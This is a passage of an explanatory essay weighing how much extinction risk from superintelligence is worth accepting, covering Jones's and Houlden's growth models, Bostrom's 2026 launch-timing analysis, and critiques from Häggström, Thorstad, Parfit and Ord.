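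Counting the growth that would happen without AI shortens the best running time. For γ = 1.01, 10% growth with AI and a yearly risk of 1%, it falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In some other cases, including Jones's example with γ = 2 (at least with a discount rate of 2%), people should no longer run the AI at all. This is because a year of AI adds only eight percentage points to ordinary growth, and the people who benefit would have become richer anyway. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI raises growth to 30%.

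Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When it isn't worthwhile, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety, and the value falls by around 0.4%.

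Longer pauses could reduce risk further if safety keeps improving. Houlden assumes that the yearly risk falls by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would reduce a 1% risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27%. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that chose the best pause length. He said the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the original found none, so his original results understate the case for waiting. But he cautions that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that safety research would have to continue during it.

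The option to wait can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that γ is 2 in Jones's second model, that AI brings infinite consumption, and that a five-year pause would remove all the danger. The acceptable risk of going ahead today is then 1.3%, compared with 7.1% if the only alternative is never to adopt AI. If AI also halves mortality, the option to pause lowers the acceptable risk from 30.4% to about 3%. A pause that removed only part of the danger would lower it by less. Jones says that it may be best to delay until waiting longer would not reduce the risk, and that calculations like his apply at that point.

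### Which γ is right?

The evidence suggests that γ is above 1, but not how far above. Most of the empirical estimates Growiec and Prettner cite are higher than 1, and they consider a range of 0.7 to 2 wide enough to include the reasonable ones. harsimony gives a measured value of around 1.5 and says that stock traders find the betting rule implied by logarithmic utility too risky even for trading.

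Jones gives no results for γ = 1.5, but his second formula yields an acceptable risk of about 10% for growth of 10% a year and about 17% for infinite consumption, with no change in mortality. These figures are at least double those for γ = 2. The claim that wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent is therefore well supported if γ is 2 or more, but rather less so if it is 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner think most realistic.

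Estimates of γ from ordinary life may also not apply to this choice. Economists often infer γ from how people spread their consumption over time, and nobody has observed people choosing between a 55-fold rise in income and a chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that the same number need not describe both kinds of decision, and call its use for existential risk "uncharted territory". They suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because when one person dies, others survive and have children. If so, using a γ estimated from individual choices would overstate the acceptable risk.

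Jones's formula could also err in the other direction, by undervaluing growth. Houlden relays a point from the economist Philip Trammell that the ceiling on well-being may itself rise as people invent new things to buy. A thousand years ago, someone with unlimited money could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone. Jones estimates the ceiling from what Americans pay for safety today, and they can only value goods they know about. If superintelligence invented enough new kinds of goods, being rich could be worth far more than his formula allows, and so could the gamble. This is possible, but it is a guess about unknown products, and it would need very strong support to justify risking everyone's life.

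## Why a high risk could be worth running for people alive today

Adding longer lives to Jones's model raised the acceptable risk to more than a quarter, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom bases his whole case on longer lives. He supposes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and calculates how much risk of extinction people alive today should accept for that chance.

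Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which several opponents of the race to superintelligence have used. Someone with severe heart disease may have several months left. Her chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. An operation could kill her at once or give her many more years in better health. Refusing it isn't safe, and Bostrom thinks refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in the title of their book that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within several decades.

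### Now or never

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

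(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proved incurable, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each year after success were also twice as good as a year now, it would rise to 66.7%, or 98.6% for lives of 1,400 years. Even 33% is above the 10–25% that Amodei has given for events going catastrophically wrong, so the argument can justify a large gamble without lives of 1,400 years, but only if the alternative is never building superintelligence.

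### Choosing the date

The heart patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Similarly, people could delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, although some people would die in the meantime.

Suppose the risk P falls by a share r each year, and people die at a hazard rate h. If they wait one more year, a share h of them will die and miss a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. The loss is h × (1 − P). The gain is the fall in risk, r × P. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

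P = h / (h + r)

People with 40 years left on average have a 2.5% chance of dying each year (h). If the risk of catastrophe from AI falls by 5% of its current level each year (r), they should launch when it reaches h/(h + r) = 2.5/7.5, or 33%. Starting from 50%, that takes about eight years. Because the rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, people who repeat the calculation every year won't keep putting off the launch.

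This version leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait. Bostrom's own formula includes that value, and gives a wait of 8.8 years and a risk of 32% at launch. Life expectancy with that wait is about 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes before the launch.

The table compares the simple rule with the waits in his model. The row for 5% comes from his formula, since he doesn't tabulate that rate. (For large yearly falls, r in the rule has to be the continuous rate, which is 0.69 for a fall of 50% a year.)

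| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch, simple rule | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 33% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

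Bostrom prints 14.3 years in place of 31.4 in the top right corner, apparently by mistake, because his formula gives the longer wait.

The best wait before launching is short when safety improves very fast, because the danger is soon gone. It is also short, or zero, when safety improves very slowly and the risk isn't extreme, because waiting achieves little. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, or when the risk is so high that even slow progress is worth waiting for. If safety doesn't improve at all, the choice is again between launching now and never launching, and launching is better for people alive today at any risk below 97%.

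### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one lived next year. Bostrom then adds three changes, one after another: a discount rate of 3% a year, a life after success that is twice as good as life now, and risk aversion over years of life. The table shows the effect of each. The waiting times are Bostrom's and assume a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The acceptable risks for a choice between now and never follow from his formulas.

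| Assumptions | Acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And risk aversion of 0.26 | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years lowers the 97% figure by far the most. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, so they shouldn't accept a 50% chance of losing what they have to get it. If safety improves by only 1% a year, discounting also changes the best response to a 50% risk from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

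Better lives after success shorten the wait, but only up to a point. Even if those lives were 10,000 times as good as ours, someone with a 3% discount rate who sees the risk fall by 10% a year should wait until it reaches about 34%. By then, even better lives would hardly change the timing, which depends mainly on the chance of surviving to enjoy them. Discounting, which lengthened the wait before, shortens it when the benefits are this large, because delay reduces their value. Without discounting, the same person would wait until the risk fell to 19%.

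Here γ, the measure of risk aversion from the last section, applies to life-years instead of consumption. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. A person with that value would need about a 60% chance of survival to accept the gamble. This level of risk aversion makes people only slightly more cautious.

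A higher γ would make the acceptable risk much lower. With no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, a γ of 0.26 lowers it from 97% to 93%, but a γ of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. At a γ of 1 or above, immediate death is infinitely bad in Bostrom's formula, so no risk of it would be worth taking. The estimates he uses run from 0.15 to 0.35, but they come from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would value their thousandth year in the way those studies imply.

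### Old and young, sick and well

The best date also differs from person to person. Under the simple rule, if the risk falls by 5% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk is below 67%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%, should want to wait until it is below 1.4%, though that threshold will rise as she ages. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and many of them may not survive a long delay.

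These differences also cast doubt on the average of 2.5%. A constant death rate of one in 40 a year matches the 40 years that people have left on average, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the near future. It implies about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.8% of the population. With h at 0.8% and r at 5%, the rule gives a launch risk of 14% and a wait of about 26 years from a starting risk of 50%. The true answer for people now alive lies between 8 and 26 years, since their death rate will rise as they age. Wars or other disasters could raise it too, but his shortest waits assume a higher death rate than the world has today.

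Many people think a policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom expects this view to favor an earlier date for advanced AI, because the sick and the old are among the worst off and gain most from speed. Extra weight for people in poor countries should also favor an earlier date, since Bostrom finds that they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

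Whether giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier or later date for advanced AI depends on what makes a person badly off. If it is having few years left, or a short life in total, Bostrom thinks the extra weight generally favours an earlier date, though he is less sure about total lifespan in poor countries. If it is having lived only a few years so far, the extra weight goes to the young and favours delay. Bostrom rejects this last measure. In his example, two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived less.

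Bostrom gives more attention to the view that a life is complete at around 70 and that later years add little. That view implies that the old would gain little from superintelligence, the young could lose decades, and the best date for it would be much later. He replies that people undervalue late years because those years now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much they would value another thousand years.

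### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research may advance unevenly. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods, with the second starting when developers first have a system they could deploy as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he doesn't sharply separate from superintelligence. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and can't be sure their methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects rapid progress at the start of this second period, but thinks it will soon slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

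In one of his scenarios, the capability already exists, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A risk that starts at 50% is 35% after 0.3 years and 26% after 1.3 years. In his model, people should launch at that point, because waiting another year would remove only 1.3 percentage points of risk, and that benefit is smaller than the loss from the year's deaths and discounting. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 5%, and a little over six years if it starts at 80%.

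Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, because a month of delay adds more safety just after the capability arrives than it does earlier. In many of his scenarios, people should even speed up the first stage if they can.

Speeding up can add a lot of risk. Suppose the capability is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk today is 50%. In Bostrom's model, if nobody speeds up the first stage, the best plan is to launch after 11.3 years, at a risk of about 16%. If people could reach the capability immediately, the best plan would be to launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of 26%. They would accept ten more percentage points of extinction risk to save ten years. In the model, about 22% of people would die of ordinary causes during those ten years,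 so the trade looks worthwhile. At the current world death rate, the share would be around 8%, and the trade would no longer be worthwhile unless people also discounted the future. The advice to pause late is therefore better supported than the advice to hurry.

The advice to pause late also assumes that the burst of safety progress will come. If it didn't, or if the new system proved harder to study than earlier ones, a late pause would achieve less. Bostrom's rates for each stage are illustrative and not based on measurements.

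He also considers testing during the pause. He assumes that the true risk at the start is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a current risk of 30% fails the test 30% of the time. The tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they tend to expose the most dangerous systems. Testing lengthens the average pause in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one, it extends the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better with testing in every scenario because they can launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones. That benefit disappears if whoever controls the system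 ignores the results.

### Objections to the model

Some objections would apply even if only people alive today counted. One is that medicine might extend their lives without superintelligence. Bostrom models this possibility. If mortality fell to the 1-in-1,400 level as soon as the capability existed, the best pause in the scenario above, starting from a 50% risk, would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a 1.5% discount rate. He also says that a treatment that was foreseeable but not yet available might justify waiting 50 years. Critics object that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

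The omission greatly affects the first result. Suppose there is a chance q that people alive today will reach a life expectancy of 1,400 years some other way. The acceptable risk then falls from 97% to (1 − q) × 97%, which is 87% if q is 10% and 49% if q is 50%. The other way could be better medicine or a superintelligence that people build later and more safely.

Bostrom replied to readers that research on longevity has been slow so far, but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come late. Some readers also asked about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thinks current methods have a fair chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. These are reasonable grounds for keeping q low. However, he gave no number, so his tables effectively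 set q at zero.

The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the acceptable chance of building one could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction. Critics answer that survivors might wish they had died, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to rule everyone else permanently. If the harm of a catastrophe equaled the benefit of 1,400 years of good life, the acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97% to 49%.

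Other readers object that Bostrom measures people's interests only in years and quality of life, when ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want to live in a world they understand, and want humanity to survive. Someone who accepts surgery decides for herself what matters, whereas in Bostrom's model a planner decides for her by adding up her years. Bostrom does discuss love for family, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer an earlier one for hers.

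A wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out in this way, and even a weak one can change the answer. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people in Bostrom's basic model who care only about their own lifespans launch after 8.8 years, at a risk of 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. This fairly small sacrifice about halves the risk because life expectancy falls only slowly when people wait past the best date for their own lifespans. A person-affecting view could include such a wish, because existing people hold it. The objection is therefore to how Bostrom measures their interests, and someone can accept it without valuing future generations for their own sake.

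### Objections to the premise

In a footnote, Bostrom says that P(doom) in the model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A critic argued that, on this reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than an arrangement that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call that arrangement monstrous. Yet if future people matter even slightly, the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because it will probably leave nobody, whereas the surviving 3% could have descendants.

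Bostrom replied that his first model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would still rise at risks up to that level, and his later models include considerations that the first leaves out. He also suggested that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The survivors of such killing would also fare far better than the dead, which people who care about equality would count against it.

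The first reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Under the more elaborate models, launching is also the better choice in many cases where the risk is 20% or more, and each has a matching arrangement in which a fifth of humanity dies for the benefit of the rest. The contrast between killing and letting technology advance is weaker than it sounds, since a launch would be a deliberate act by people who knew the odds. The reply about equality explains why the arrangement is bad but doesn't make the gamble any better. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths has a reason to reject the model's basic equation, and that reason directly challenges the person-affecting view.

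Several readers said that this view is too far from what people believe to guide policy, because it gives no weight to whether humanity continues. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend it as the whole truth. He regards it as one part of a more plausible outlook, worth working out separately, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. On the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile.

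Häggström, who had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, objects to both the premise and the way the paper uses it. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a person-affecting view. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may never appear.

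Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want even for themselves. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and that they certainly wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, and it criticizes the model more than its premise. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient chooses for herself and risks only her own life.

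Part of the criticism overstates what Bostrom found. Häggström writes, correctly, that immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk, but in the tables this happens only when safety never improves and people don't discount the future. Under most of the other assumptions, Bostrom finds that it is best to wait for years at that level of risk. But Häggström's worry about how policymakers will read the paper is reasonable, because the surgery comparison is far easier to remember than the conditions attached to it.

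### What Bostrom says about policy

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. It assumes that one decision-maker can set the date of superintelligence, whereas many governments and companies influence that date and none controls it. An attempt to reach the ideal date could produce a worse one, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. He also leaves out future generations and some stranger questions that he considers important but hard to handle, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

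In the version he posted online, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that determining the best date overall would require considering other factors. He had planned to include an analysis from the impersonal view but dropped it because the paper was already long.

An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The launch rule also accepts more risk for an individual than for humanity, because a person's hazard rate includes heart disease and old age, while humanity's includes only the things that could end it. If those amounted to 0.1% a year and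 the risk from AI fell by 5% a year, the rule would favour launching once the AI risk had fallen to about 2%, compared with 33% for the average person in Bostrom's model.

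## How counting future generations changes the answer

Humanity can wait much longer for superintelligence than any one person can. This matters a great deal on the impersonal view, because the people alive today are a tiny part of what an existential catastrophe would destroy, and most of the loss would be future lives that never begin. If those lives count in full, even a minute reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation, including decades without superintelligence.

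### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if some people survive, nearly all of human history may still be to come.

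With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more, so Parfit's claim depends on future people. It also depends on the survivors recovering, because otherwise the first war would be an existential catastrophe too. Maheshwari's *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* retells the story with a dark age that could last centuries, which is still very short compared with a billion years.

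*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million times today's population. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, a $1 trillion safety programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by a billionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.03 percentage points when only present Americans are counted.

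Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, builds on Parfit by arguing that the danger is unusually high now. He argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to use that power safely, and that unless it protects its future within the next few centuries, it will probably lose it. He puts the total existential risk this century at one in six. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, and perhaps far longer. He considers it rash to risk that future "just for some very fleeting gain".

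### Safety before speed

One argument for building advanced technology quickly is that delay reduces the number of people who will ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by settling space later. He assumes that our supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those assumptions, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by those stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

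Yet Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk also loses 1% of it in expectation. He therefore says that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The limit on the wait is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first, so in the launch rule from the last section, P = h / (h + r), h becomes the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

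| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard (h) | AI risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person alive today | 2.5% | 33% | 8 years |
| Humanity, high background risk | 1% | 17% | 22 years |
| Humanity, illustrative case | 0.1% | 2% | 65 years |
| Humanity, low background risk | 0.01% | 0.2% | 110 years |

The illustrative 0.1% is close to what Ord's estimates imply. If the total risk this century is one in six and the risk from AI is one in ten, the risk from all other causes is about 0.08% a year. The economist Nicholas Stern has also used 0.1%. However, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to one of the critics below, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this is at least ten times too high.

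In the illustrative case, launching at once gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. Waiting eight years raises it to 66%, and waiting 65 years raises it to 92%, even after allowing for the other dangers. But most people alive today would die before a launch 65 years from now, and the rule gives no weight to that.

The long wait also makes sense only if safety keeps improving for 65 years. If progress stopped for good after 30 years, when the AI risk had fallen to 11%, people should launch then, because further waiting would only expose humanity to the other dangers.

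### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count in full. But he objects that people who think extinction is likely can't also assume that humanity has a billion years ahead of it.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

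v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose a safety programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The programme is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century of human life, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk gives the programme more to remove, but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century of human life. Each percentage point removed is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%.

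That is still a lot, though far from astronomical. A programme that cut a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points would add half a year of life, in expectation, for each of 8 billion people. If it cost $400 billion, like the package that Shulman and Thornley price, each year of life would cost about $100. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) uses the same figure as a benchmark for the best global health charities. On this model, reducing extinction risk is a good use of money, but it doesn't outweigh everything else.

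Making later centuries more valuable adds much to the value of reducing risk only if the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, even removing a tenth of the risk in every century, not just this one, is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

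Thorstad also argues that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is much larger than it sounds. Bostrom multiplies it by all the lives of the next billion years, so it must be a change in humanity's chance of surviving that whole period. For that chance to be even one in 100 million, the risk per century would have to be under two in a million. Present generations may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less influence over the next 10 million centuries.

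The future population could also be small. Current fertility trends, which Thorstad takes from the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, imply that only 20–30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at most 300 lives, instead of 100 million. But these projections extend today's family sizes over many centuries, and they leave out any conscious minds that might run on computers. Superintelligence could change family sizes and create such minds, so the projections are weak evidence about a world that has it.

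Thorstad's objection weakens the case for large sacrifices more than the case for delay. Suppose other dangers continue forever at 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, and life after a successful launch is many times better than life now. The launch rule still holds, because the constant danger shortens the future, so each year of delay is a larger share of it. Under these assumptions, people should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 4%, which takes about 49 years from a starting risk of 50%.

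### A time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best reply to his argument is the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table gives his figures for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life. He assumes the risk is 20% a century until the dangerous period ends.

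| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing the risk of catastrophe now has very large value only if the danger soon ends almost completely. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Protection is well worth buying for the first, who may go on to live a long life. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

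Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would make it hundreds of times safer. Thorstad's reasoning implies that even if all countries acted as one, the risk would matter at most twenty times as much to a country with 5% of the world's people. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 a century, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

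Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that, as in Jones's model, survival matters more to people as they grow richer, so they should spend more on safety until the danger almost disappears. Thorstad considers this one of the better arguments but objects that the main risks come from new technology, whereas Aschenbrenner's model assumes they come from consumption. Countries may also spend too little on safety, since each would prefer the others to pay.

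In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because he finds the questions it raises difficult to address in one paper. This is a large omission for a decision about superintelligence. Bostrom gives three reasons to expect low risk once technology is close to its limits: space colonies would survive a disaster on any one planet, few dangerous inventions would remain, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. None of this is certain, and rival powers with superintelligence might be more dangerous than today's. But people who expect superintelligence to cure ageing can't easily dismiss the possibility that it could also prevent pandemics and wars.

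Humanity's expected future can be very long even if the chance of lasting that long is small. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* reports his rough estimate that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Those figures give an expected future of about 10 billion years.

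A 1% chance of a long future also makes a large difference in Thorstad's own model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and humanity is then safe for a billion years. Removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk raises the chance of getting through both centuries by 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying this by 10 million centuries and by the 1% chance gives an expected gain of 1,600 centuries. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils are reasonable, but to rule out a very large value he would need to be nearly certain that the danger won't end.

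### Do people who may never exist count?

On the person-affecting view, failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so the 10¹⁶ future lives that extinction would prevent don't make it any worse. Extinction is bad on this view because it kills people, and perhaps because it cuts short plans and traditions.

In 2003 Bostrom considered what would follow if only people alive today counted. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, which he called a large disaster, roughly comparable to world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If some people alive today might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, developing it quickly would matter too. His 2026 paper develops this last point.

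Ord replies that preventing other existential catastrophes, such as an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, still matters on nearly all views of this kind. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* quotes his conclusion that the disagreement has little practical effect, since most things that threaten extinction also threaten such a collapse. This argument works better for nuclear war, which could leave survivors in a ruined world, than for AI, because a superintelligence that tried to get rid of humans might leave no survivors.

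Ord also gives reasons that don't depend on possible people. EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists five foundations for his concern: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's possible significance in the cosmos. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. These are good reasons to treat extinction as worse than 8 billion separate deaths. But they don't establish how much worse it is, so they can't support the claim that a billionth of a percentage point is worth $1 trillion.

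Averaging the two views by how likely each is to be right seems a poor way to handle uncertainty about whether possible people count, because it favours whichever view has the largest stakes. If someone gives the impersonal view a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives become 10¹⁴, which is still thousands of times the present population. Her answer would then depend almost entirely on a view she thinks is probably false. Bostrom calls it an open question exactly how to allow for moral uncertainty.

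### What if the future is bad?

The figures also assume that future lives will be good. In 2003 Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to settle the stars could presumably make life worth living. Ten years later he discussed futures in which humanity reaches the limits of technology but wastes its potential, for example by replacing people with machines that are not conscious. He also accepted that one existential catastrophe could be good if it prevented a worse one.

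Suppose a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good. If the chance of a good future is 90%, the expected value of survival is 80% of what it would be with no chance of a bad future. If the chance is 60%, the value falls to 20%, so Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would count as 2 × 10¹⁵. Below 50%, preventing extinction would do more harm than good in expectation. The stakes remain enormous with a moderate chance of a bad future, but anyone who puts that chance close to 50% can't be sure whether preventing extinction would do more good than harm.

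Bostrom answers that survival keeps humanity's options open, so people who don't yet know what a good future looks like can aim to become wiser before they decide. This reply is strong only if people keep the power to change course, which a dictator or a hostile AI could take from them. A bad future that people can't change is one of the dangers of launching too early. If every failed launch led to a future as bad as success would be good, the launch rule with a 0.1% background risk would require the AI risk to fall to about 1% instead of 2%.

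### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to save a million lives tomorrow by magic. You give him a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth, so his promise has an expected value of a millionth of a life, and you refuse. He then raises his offer to 10³⁰ lives. Unless your trust in him falls as fast as his promises grow, you would maximize expected value by handing over the wallet. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth betting on. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast value decide everything.

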